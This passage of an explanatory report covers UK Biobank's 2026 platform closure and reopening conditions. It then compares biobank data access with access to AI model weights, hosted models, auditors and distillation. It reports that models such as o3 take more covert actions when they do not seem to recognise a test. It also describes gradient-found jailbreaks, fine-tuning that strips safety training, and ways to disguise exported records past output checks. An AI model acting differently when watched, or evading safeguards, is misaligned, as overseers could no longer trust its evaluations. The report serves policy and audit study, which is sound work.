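The email went to far more people than the about 3,000 who used the platform in a typical month. At their 2025 rate, those users would have run more than 56 million hours of computing in the seven months to late November. They can run many of those jobs later, but doctoral students can't always postpone their deadlines.

Researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed, or might miss, deadlines for theses and conference papers. Others worried about milestones promised to funders or projects they had already paid for. Scientists from universities and companies also wrote privately to senior staff about the likely consequences of the closure. Most accepted that it was necessary but were losing patience because nobody could tell them when it would end.

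Up to 7 May, UK Biobank received 97 requests for help about the incident and 1,182 about ordinary matters. The total was, if anything, a little low for two weeks, since it usually gets about 750 requests a week. This is only weak evidence that the closure did little harm, because researchers who could not log in and had read the notice had no reason to ask for help, and for most of that period researchers still expected to be back in May.

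UK Biobank took on some of the cost of the closure. Researchers had to pay only what they owed up to 22 April, and Collins promised not to charge them for storing files during the closure or for jobs the shutdown had interrupted. The committee describes the financial effect on the charity as direct and serious but gives no figure.

UK Biobank also extended all projects and computing credits by six months, according to its *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*. That was reasonable in July, when it hoped to reopen in September, but by late October the closure had lasted longer than the extension. The extension also doesn't cover the salary of a postdoctoral researcher whose grant has run out.

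Teams that had moved to the platform had to stop work when it closed. In April, about 1,200 other projects were still using data they had downloaded before mid-2024, and those teams could presumably continue. UK Biobank wants those projects to move to the platform too, but the closure gave them a good reason to hesitate.

UK Biobank also stopped releasing new data, and its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027. GP records already had to wait for an output check, and UK Biobank now applies the same condition to all newly linked health records.

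### Who may return

UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations in June. Several were about management, such as telling a board committee about an incident within 24 hours and creating a dedicated security team. Others affected researchers directly, such as a full review of how UK Biobank approves and monitors them, including whether it should use stronger penalties.

Under the plan UK Biobank published in July, researchers regain access only if they and their institutions have completed the required training, filed their annual reports and confirmed that they have deleted the data from finished projects. UK Biobank said it would write to a lead person at each institution to arrange the confirmations, and individually contact researchers who did not meet the conditions.

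This gave UK Biobank leverage it had lacked when it was chasing about 700 institutions for overdue confirmations. A professor who ignored a reminder about an old project used to risk little, but could now keep colleagues in other departments off the platform, giving them good reason to complain. The threat of losing access is still weak against an institution with no current projects.

In its July plan, UK Biobank also warned researchers to check their code before posting it publicly. It will treat any participant data in a public repository as a material breach of contract and impose sanctions, even if the researcher uploaded it by mistake.

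Researchers had no control over two other conditions. UK Biobank explains in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* that outside experts first had to confirm that the platform was secure. The public bodies that supply health records, such as NHS England, then had to be satisfied with its security. UK Biobank needed their approval before it could reopen any of the platform, so even a team that studied only brain scans had to wait for it.

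Inoue's ethics article on the April incident supports this general direction. Inoue argues that, in addition to the initial review, a data holder should keep overseeing approved researchers in proportion to the risk. Caixin reported in November that UK Biobank would examine the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, and look more actively for violations. These checks would make it harder, but not impossible, for an outsider to borrow an account.

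### Checking results by hand, then by software

The committee's June report made an output check a condition of reopening. It expected people to do the checking at first and software to take over in early 2027. Under the July plan, researchers would instead return from September to analyse data, but they could not take any results out at first. Later in 2026, UK Biobank would introduce a manual check "with only limited capacity". By early 2027, it aimed to have an automated system that could handle everyone's results.

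This departs from the wording of the June condition but keeps its purpose, since no output needs checking if no files leave the platform. But it makes the first stage much less useful. The gout team could refit its model and view the estimates on screen, but it could not send the table of variants to a journal. A student close to finishing a thesis might have to wait for a single figure from the platform.

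UK Biobank earlier estimated that manual checking at full scale would take more than 80 full-time staff. If each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, 80 of them provide about 10,700 hours a month, or roughly three and a half hours for each of the platform's 3,000 monthly users. A team of eight could give each user about 20 minutes a month. That may be enough to check a few small tables but not the many intermediate files that researchers are used to exporting, so UK Biobank will have to decide whose files to check first.

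UK Biobank's critics thought it should always have had independent review. BMJ Group's *Trust without safeguards* calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services. It argues that researchers are not experts in how results can reveal individuals, so a mature service separates permission to analyse data from permission to release results. Under that principle, files need review whether or not the researcher is honest.

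It is harder to say whether software can provide that review. Software is well suited to some of the work. UK Biobank confirmed that the records in the April listings were real by comparing them with its own data, and a program could make the same comparison before a file leaves. It could also look for participant codes, or for a table with about as many rows as a project has participants. These tests would probably catch a careless researcher or someone who had only renamed a table.

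Someone trying to get past the check could replace the codes, change the values slightly, or split the table into small files that each look like results. Conversely, some legitimate results, such as the gout team's large table of variants, look suspicious.

Suppose researchers submit 10,000 files a month, ten of which contain participant records, and the software stops 95% of those ten and 2% of the rest. A person would then have to read about 210 files, nearly all of them harmless, instead of all 10,000. But one file containing participant records would still get through every two months on average. The software would probably catch less than 95% of files that someone had deliberately disguised, especially if they could keep submitting new versions until one passed.

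These errors are a good reason to keep people involved. UK Biobank could have staff read a random sample of the files the software approves, to see how often it is wrong, and could limit how many files each project may submit. Both measures would be less convenient than the automatic release researchers are hoping for.

UK Biobank also planned to block uploads from untrusted sources. Someone might use an uploaded dataset to identify participants, or an uploaded program to disguise records before export. The restriction could be awkward for laboratories that rely on their own or specialised software, such as imaging groups.

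### The government's guidance of 2 July

While UK Biobank was planning its reopening, the UK government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for government-funded organisations that hold genetic data. It covers how they should decide who gets access and how approved users should reach the data, and it refers to existing rules on cyber security and staff. The guidance very probably applies to UK Biobank, whose funders include the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research.

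The Health Research Authority, which coordinates the rules for health research in the UK, welcomed the guidance. Its *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes an approach in which major data holders provide access through secure data environments, control access from abroad and base their security on the Five Safes. The government adopted much the same preference for secure environments for NHS records in 2022, and this approach extends it to genetic data, whereas NIH still sends out copies of data.

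The guidance sets out issues for data holders to consider when someone applies from another country. That appears to leave the decision with the holder, whereas NIH bars institutions in six named countries whatever their project. Judging each application lets a holder accept a well-run foreign hospital and refuse a careless one. But it takes more work, and a holder may find it hard to check how a distant institution manages its accounts. UK Biobank had approved every Chinese project it traced the April listings to.

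The guidance concerns genomic data, but the tables exported in April held health records and similar information. This difference may not matter much in practice, because UK Biobank keeps both kinds of data on the same platform. The committee was also expecting guidelines on secure data environments from the Department of Health and Social Care, and recommended that the UKB-RAP meet them.

The Health Research Authority warned against relying on the platforms alone. Jonathan Fennelly-Barnwell, its interim director of approvals, called secure environments and output controls important parts of a wider system. He wanted each study's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, to monitor how researchers' access to data fits with the rest of the study. In the April case, a hospital doing this might have noticed that a temporary employee was using a colleague's account.

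### From a May reopening to a December one

UK Biobank's forecasts changed repeatedly during the closure:

| Date in 2026 | When researchers could return | When results could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | First part of May | After a technical restriction on downloads |
| 14 May | No date; news promised for early June | No date |
| 4 June | After an output check was in place | Manual check first, automated check in early 2027 |
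| July | In phases from September | Limited manual check later in 2026, automated check by early 2027 |
| 22 October | In phases, once government and health data bodies approved | No new date |

The June report gave no reopening date. In UK Biobank's *A message for researchers*, sent with the report, Collins promised a detailed timetable within the month. The July plan included one, and BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reported that the reopening would start in September.

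By September, UK Biobank had not given a reopening date. Researchers asked for news in the comments under its plan, and one wrote on 10 September that there was none. On 14 September, another asked whether scientists could at least continue their analyses if they could not download the results. UK Biobank's staff replied to earlier comments that they were working hard to restore access and expected to have news soon.

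On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. Caixin reported that UK Biobank was then waiting for the government and the national bodies that control health data to approve the reopening. Once they did, it would contact the lead scientist of each project and let researchers back in stages. The date now depended on organisations that had little to gain from hurrying and would share the blame if more records leaked after they approved the platform.

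By late November, researchers seemed close to regaining access. On 26 November, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December "with the dataset reopening". Katie Moran, a training officer at UK Biobank, was due to explain how access would return in stages, and the programme included what researchers could take off the platform.

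The invitation does not show that the approvals had arrived or that anyone had logged back in. In early December it was still unclear which projects, if any, had access again, and whether the manual check that UK Biobank had planned to introduce before the end of the year was ready. If UK Biobank kept to the order in its July plan, the first researchers to return would be able to run analyses but not take out results.

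## Weight files and hosted models in AI, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the year Wellcome paid for UK Biobank's platform, the AI company OpenAI had to decide how to release GPT-2, a language model. Given some text, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one and repeats. The model's weights determine those probabilities, and anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run or change the model.

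OpenAI trained GPT-2 in several sizes. In 2019 it at first published only the smaller models, because it thought they would write less convincing fake news, and it released the larger ones later that year. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that withholding models by size is a crude way to control misuse, because the smaller models were also worse at harmless tasks and OpenAI had no control over what people did with the files.

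Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. People who wanted to use the chatbot could find substitute code online.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own computers. Approved users sent text through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It could monitor what users did and block those who broke the rules. It also charged for access, which gave it a commercial reason to keep the weights.

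### The case for structured access

Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". A weight file is both information that people can copy and, on the right computer, a tool they can use. A developer that keeps the file private can let people use the tool without giving them what they would need to rebuild it.

A developer can't take back a model's weight file after publishing it. Recipients can pass the file on and retrain the model to remove its safety limits. A developer that hosts the model instead can limit the number of requests, change the rules or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

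Shevlane wanted researchers to still be able to study how hosted models work. A researcher could upload an analysis program, and the developer could run it on the model and send back the results. An independent organisation could also host models for many developers and decide who gets access to what.

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules for access. He also argued that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it. Publication may even help those who already have power, since employers can put staff under AI surveillance but employees can't do the same to their employers. These points are fair, but the first answers the objection only if someone other than the developer sets the rules.

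### LLaMA and the spread of published weights

In February 2023 Meta took a middle course with its LLaMA model, vetting researchers as a biobank would and then giving them the weights. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. Meta had no technical means of stopping the files from spreading once researchers had them.

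Other developers had let anyone download their models' weights, and some people misused the models. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that people used to make child sexual abuse material. So many people had copied the model that its developer, Stability AI, had no practical way to withdraw it. In 2023 someone launched WormGPT, a tool for criminals, and claimed to have made it by training an open model, GPT-J, on data about malicious software.

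### Open and restricted models in late 2026

Companies now publish the weights of very large models. NVIDIA's list of downloadable models includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion weights, and NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion. At two bytes per weight, the DeepSeek model would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which a university could download in two and a half hours at a gigabit per second. UK Biobank's full collection would take years at that speed. Running the model is harder than downloading it, because its weights have to fit in the memory of many specialised chips.

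OpenAI publishes the weights of some smaller models but keeps its strongest ones, including GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), on its own systems. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting saved copies of it, and monitoring how it uses tools.

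Governments have also begun to influence who gets access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order under which developers would voluntarily let the government try certain models before any other partner. A classified threshold would determine which models the order covers.

### What researchers can do with each form of access

A developer can offer many forms of access between letting researchers prompt a model and handing over its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) set out which research methods each form permits.

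| Form of access | Research it permits | What the operator can see | What the operator can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Testing answers and looking for harmful ones by trial and error | Prompts and replies | The account or the model |
| Output probabilities | Measuring how likely an answer is, even a rare one | Prompts and the probabilities returned | The probabilities, without ending prompting |
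| Reading internal activations | Studying what the model represents while it processes text | The text and the internal values requested | Access to some or all of the values |
| Gradients | Searching efficiently for inputs that make the model fail | The inputs and the calculations requested | Any further calculations |
| Fine-tuning on the operator's machines | Finding out what further training can bring out | The training examples and later use of the altered model | The altered model |
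| Holding the weights | All of the above, and any other change, without an internet connection | Nothing | Only future versions and support |

Even a hosted service can't take back results it has sent to users. The operator may also choose not to keep records of what users do.

Output probabilities can save researchers a lot of work. A language model first gives each possible token i a score, zᵢ, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

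pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer to a prompt. A researcher who can only send prompts and read the replies would have to send that prompt about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. A researcher who can also see the model's token probabilities could calculate the answer's probability from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but only if they know which answer to look for.

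These numbers also reveal part of the model's design. In its last step, a typical model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed table to get its logits. Even if there are 100,000 logits, they can vary across prompts in only d independent ways. Someone who collects the logits from enough prompts can therefore work out d, which helps in estimating the model's size.

Activations are the numbers a model calculates between reading the input and producing the output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. The auditor could compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but might miss the questions on which the answers differ. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a simple classifier on them to tell which kind of user the model is answering. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence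 that the model treats both groups alike, though a better classifier might still find a difference.

Gradients measure how much a chosen result would change if each input or internal number changed slightly. Researchers use them to find odd strings of text that make a model ignore its safety training and that people would be unlikely to find by hand. They have also used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2. Open weights can therefore help people test and attack models they can't download.

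A researcher who holds the weights can also repeat an experiment years later. The operator of a hosted model may replace it, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to older versions.

### Remote experiments on the National Deep Inference Fabric

A service like the one Shevlane imagined already exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large models through software called NNsight. Northeastern University developed NDIF with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

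Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built NNsight and NDIF because few researchers could run large models themselves. They looked at 184 papers on the internals of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

In one of their examples, a researcher changes three internal values in the open model Llama 3.1 8B to see how its output changes. The experiment runs as follows:

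1. The researcher writes a short Python program with the prompt "The truth is the" and an instruction to set the three values to 10 in one of the model's middle layers.
2. NNsight turns the program into an "intervention graph", a description of each step and where it fits into the model's own calculation. It sends this description to NDIF as a text file.
3. NDIF runs the prompt on a copy of the model that is already loaded on its computers, and changes the three values when the calculation reaches them.
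4. NDIF sends back only what the researcher has marked to save, such as the final output. The change reverses the meaning of the output, so the model might produce "lie" instead of "truth".

Researchers can use the same method to read activations, calculate gradients or train small additions to the model. Their changes apply only to their own request, so many people can share one loaded model. Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, lets researchers run any code, but each needs a separate copy of the model.

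Sharing also saves time with larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models of up to 66 billion weights and found that NDIF was faster than a researcher's own allocation on a computing cluster for those with at least 3 billion. The researcher doesn't have to load the model, and the delay from sending a request is about the same for every model size.

NDIF hosts only models whose weights are public. NDIF's *Get Started* lists versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and states that all its models are open for public use. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also names OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT. The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its publicly funded computers are for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator.

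NDIF lets scientists study Llama 3.1 405B without buying a cluster, but they still can't examine the activations of models whose weights are secret, such as GPT-6 Astra. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation and argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to their own models.

A company would first want to know that nobody could copy its weights this way. Bau, who leads the team at Northeastern, proposes limiting how much data can leave. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the limit were 5 gigabytes a day for all users combined, copying the whole model would take about 400 days, and the operator would probably notice.

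The limit would also affect honest researchers. The activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 33 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, so the daily allowance would cover only about 150 texts. Bau expects researchers to analyse activations on the server and download only the results. But Casper and colleagues warn that someone might be able to reconstruct weights from certain calculated values, so an operator also has to consider which values it returns.

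### Fine-tuning on the operator's machines

Some companies let customers alter a closed model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where users could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. In such a service, a customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, and the operator trains the model further to make such answers more likely. The customer then sends prompts to the altered model, but the operator keeps the weights.

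Auditors want to fine-tune models because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. An auditor who tests only the standard version could therefore miss abilities that a customer might bring out by fine-tuning.

An operator can screen the training examples to prevent this, but then an auditor can't run the test either. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend unfiltered fine-tuning for some evaluations. For the deepest evaluations, they would also let evaluators choose the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise. An evaluator could then train the model towards a goal that is hard to express as sample answers.

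### Whether auditors need more than prompts

Before releasing a model, some developers ask outside organisations to test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that prompting alone wasn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a model may pass because the auditor missed the prompts that would make it fail. Prompting also doesn't show whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter around it, and the model may behave very differently if someone later gets past the filter. An auditor can't rely on the model's explanation of its answer either, because the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

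Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and the results of internal tests. Developers would not have to send out their weights, because an auditor could run code on the model through a controlled interface or work in a secure room at the company. Financial auditors already handle confidential information under strict contracts, and international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

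*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to prompt the model. Prompting works on any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets than deeper access. The paper also argues that prompting shows how a system would behave in practice, but it does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

The argument about behaviour in practice has weakened, because models sometimes behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the reasoning while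 the model was working, which they could not have done by prompting alone.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its activations suggested that it recognised the test in 6.5%. An auditor who could only read the text would have missed most of these cases, though the 6.5% figure depends on how well Anthropic's tools interpret activations, which is still uncertain.

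Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, fine-tuning, the model's full written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company's own staff suppress signs of test recognition during their evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo evaluates models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from these changes, but the experiment on o3 is good evidence for them. *Model access for third-parties* makes a broader case for closing the gap in access between company staff and outsiders, including independent safety researchers.

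Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to clarify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. The lowest level is mainly prompting. The middle level adds output probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning, and the highest adds gradients and full access to internal values. They would use the highest level for models with a large jump in abilities, or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation result.

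More access is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to use it. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new tests of the model's internals.

Companies worry that evaluators could leak their secrets. In a Google-supported project, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and matched each type of access with its risks. They found that even prompting carries some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. Thieves can also steal an evaluator's login details or use an account the company forgot to close. Hurel and colleagues recommend choosing protections, such as accounts that expire, for each type of access instead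 of restricting all access.

Developers still decide who gets access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only prompt them. The exceptions it names are the US and British government testing institutes and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* found that the access researchers need varies greatly by field, but a university scientist who needs activations from a leading closed model usually has no way to get them.

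### Vetted access to biology models

In 2026 OpenAI began giving vetted organisations access to specialised biology models that it doesn't offer to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first in April. GPT-Rosalind can help scientists interpret genetic data, search databases and plan experiments. In one test on unpublished data, it predicted how RNA sequences would function, and the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI restricts access because the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin.

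At first only business customers in the United States could apply, but in September OpenAI opened the programme to organisations worldwide. To qualify, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how organisations get access. An authorised representative describes the organisation's research and intended use, and OpenAI decides which of two tiers the organisation qualifies for. An owner or administrator then accepts the terms and turns on access for named staff. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate plan, which does not include the API.

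| | Discovery tier | Research tier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments | Frontier biological research |
| Models | An older Rosalind model | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Monitoring | Stricter | Less strict |
| Approval | Review of the organisation's application | Further review for organisations moving up from Discovery |

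OpenAI monitors organisations less closely once it has vetted them more thoroughly. This is convenient for experienced laboratories, but it makes the vetting more important. Staff are also not allowed to share their login details.

In both tiers, only authorised staff may use the models, and only for internal work. A drug company could use GPT-Rosalind to look for new treatments but could not build it into a product for customers. If the gout team had access, it could ask which genes near its variants were worth studying next.

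OpenAI runs another programme for organisations that don't need a specialised model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers them OpenAI's general models for legitimate biological work if they provide more information about themselves and their plans.

In both programmes, researchers use the models through OpenAI's services, and OpenAI keeps the weights. Vetting affects which models they can use and how strict the safeguards are, but it doesn't entitle them to study the models' internals. Access to even a version without safeguards would count as prompting in Charnock and colleagues' scheme if researchers could only send it text and read the replies.

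## How far the biobank experience applies to model weights

Biobanks wrote their rules to protect the people in their records. AI developers who keep their weights private worry mainly about misuse of the model or losing business to a rival. Applying the biobank experience to model weights therefore takes some inference, and it works much better on some points than others.

### Recalling a copy

Neither a biobank nor an AI developer can take back a file it has sent out. Shevlane argues this about weights, and for health records there is good evidence in the roughly 700 institutions that had not confirmed deleting UK Biobank's data. Published weights are probably even harder to recall, because a developer that lets anyone download its model has no list of users to contact. NIH once got 49 users to destroy a dataset because it had approved each of them and knew whom to ask.

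A published model usually becomes less dangerous with time. OpenAI worried in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, but anyone who wanted to do that now would pick a newer model. A leaked biobank record can do harm for much longer than most leaked models, because a participant's genome stays the same for life and a diagnosis from 2010 can still embarrass someone in 2040.

That is a good reason to worry less about old models, but it doesn't apply to every model. If someone used a model to find weaknesses in software, most of the damage could come in the first few months, before developers fixed them. However, a model that could help design a dangerous virus would stay dangerous even after better models appeared.

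The biobank record also suggests that the order of decisions matters. All of Us began with a closed platform and had no downloaded copies to recover, whereas copies of UK Biobank's data remained outside its platform almost two years after it stopped routine downloads. A developer that is unsure about a model's risks can host it first and publish the weights later, but it can't take back weights it has already published. However, a company with paying customers may never find a good moment to publish, so outsiders would have reason to ask in advance for a release date or a condition for release.

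### Size

UK Biobank had to keep whole genomes on a platform because they were too large to send. Weights are much smaller. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At a steady gigabit per second, sending it takes:

10¹² bytes × 8 / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Developers can choose how much space to use for each weight, usually losing some accuracy if they make the file smaller, but this choice changes the answer by only a few hours.

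| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| A trillion weights at half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |
| All of UK Biobank's data in 2024 | 30,000 TB | 7.6 years |

Even a very large model is easy to copy, which makes it more like UK Biobank's health records than its genomes. Slow connections won't prevent downloads, so the developer has to decide whether to allow them.

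A university would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model's weights. Many university laboratories can't afford that, so they would use a hosted copy even if the weights were public, as researchers already do on NDIF. The cost of chips does little to prevent misuse by a government or a large company, and mostly excludes students and small laboratories, whom cloud platforms for genetic data were supposed to help. Publishing the weights at least lets them choose a host and switch to another if it closes.

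### Answers that cause harm or train a rival

A biobank can release results and keep its records because a reviewer can usually tell them apart. An AI company has no similar way to separate a safe product from what it is protecting. A hosted model's explanation of how to break into a hospital's computers may be dangerous even if it contains none of the company's secrets.

Biobank results can also hurt people, even when they identify nobody. All of Us trains its researchers to avoid stigmatising groups because a true statistic about an ethnic minority can do harm. But that harm usually comes through publication, where other scientists can see the claim and answer it. A person who gets instructions from a model can act on them in private, so the developer has more reason to control the model's individual answers.

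Ordinary answers can also help a competitor build its own model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many prompts and saves the answers, then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to reduce:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

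Here q is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given everything before it. L falls to zero if the student is certain to give the same answer. The student's developer never needs the teacher's weights. If the hosted model also returns probabilities for the tokens it did not choose, the student can learn more from each answer. Auditors want the same probabilities to measure rare behaviour, so a company has a commercial reason to refuse their reasonable request.

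On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies published an advisory on what the NSA announcement calls "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop reports that the agencies described systems that spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms.

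American companies had made similar accusations in February. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

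These accounts come from the companies that lost business and from a government competing with China. The agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The dispute is over copying a rival's model without permission.

Distillation resembles the unchecked exports from UK Biobank's platform in that people used a normal function of the service to take out material the operator wanted to keep. They did not have to break into the operator's file storage, though in some cases they used accounts they had no right to use.

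Limits on volume help little in either case. Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, all 16 million would total 64 gigabytes, roughly a fifteenth of the trillion-weight file. Bau's proposed limit on outgoing data could slow the theft of weights, but a distiller needs far less data. The alarm for large transfers at All of Us has a similar weakness.

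The parallel has limits because a table exported from UK Biobank contains the actual records, whereas a student model trained by distillation imitates its teacher and may be worse. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued that abilities gained through distillation may not last as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

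The more important difference is that a reviewer can recognise a table of participants' data, but a distiller may receive the same answer as an honest customer. Output checks are the best remedy for UK Biobank's problem, and AI companies have no close equivalent. They can filter out dangerous answers, but to guard against distillation they have to rely on checking users' identities and looking for patterns across accounts. At UK Biobank, account checks did not stop people from using colleagues' logins, and monitoring did not detect the sale.

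### Whether a substitute is available

Keeping a model private prevents less harm if people can download another one that is just as good at the dangerous task. The seller of WormGPT claimed to have built it from an open model, in which case closing an OpenAI account would not have stopped it. Nobody can get around a biobank's restrictions this way, because someone who wants a particular UK Biobank participant's diagnoses won't find them in FinnGen.

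Researchers can partly substitute one cohort for another. A common variant that raises the risk of gout in UK Biobank will probably do so in All of Us too. This makes closing one cohort less harmful to research but does not protect the privacy of its participants.

How much protection hosting gives therefore depends on how far the hosted model is ahead of freely available ones. If the accusations about distillation are true, the American models must have had a useful lead, since a company would have little reason to open thousands of false accounts to copy a model no better than one it could download for free. But distillation also shortens that lead. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone may already be able to download some of what it learned from American models. In that case hosting delays the spread of an ability, perhaps by long enough for others to prepare, but does not stop it.

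A criminal can use any model that has the ability they want, but an auditor investigating whether GPT-6 Astra hides its actions has to study GPT-6 Astra itself. As open models catch up, a company has a weaker safety argument for refusing auditors access to its model's internals, while auditors need that access as much as before. The company may still have good commercial reasons to refuse.

### Depending on the operator

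UK Biobank's closure stopped every analysis on its platform at once. Researchers who use a hosted AI model run the same risk. The company can also change the model while keeping its name, which is harder to notice than a closure.

Suppose one team finds that a hosted model gives unsafe advice in 130 of 1,000 tests. A year later, a second team sends the same prompts and counts 90. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is:

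√(0.13 × 0.87 / 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The rates differ by 0.04, nearly three times as much, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company may have changed the model, or the teams may have judged the answers differently. A third team could find out by rerunning the test on the original weights. Without those weights, the company can reply that it has fixed the problem, and nobody outside the company can check whether the problem was ever as bad as the first team reported.

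Dependence on the operator is a greater problem for AI research than for genetics. UK Biobank has little to gain from a particular finding about gout, but an AI company has an interest in the results of an audit of its own product. The company also decides who gets access, so researchers who need their accounts for the next study may be careful about what they publish, even if the company never cuts off a critic.

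A company could also remedy this without sending out the weights, by keeping dated versions that it promises not to change or by giving copies to an independent host of the kind Shevlane proposed. But somebody has to pay for the chips that run an old model. All of Us is a public programme with good reason to help scientists repeat each other's work, yet its new Workbench offers only the three latest versions of its data. Companies are unlikely to keep every old model running indefinitely.

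Independent copies also reduce safety. UK Biobank could stop exports from its platform because it had only one place to shut down. If ten universities each held a copy of a dangerous model, the developer would have to persuade all of them to switch it off, and a thief would have ten places to steal it from.

### Models trained on participants' records

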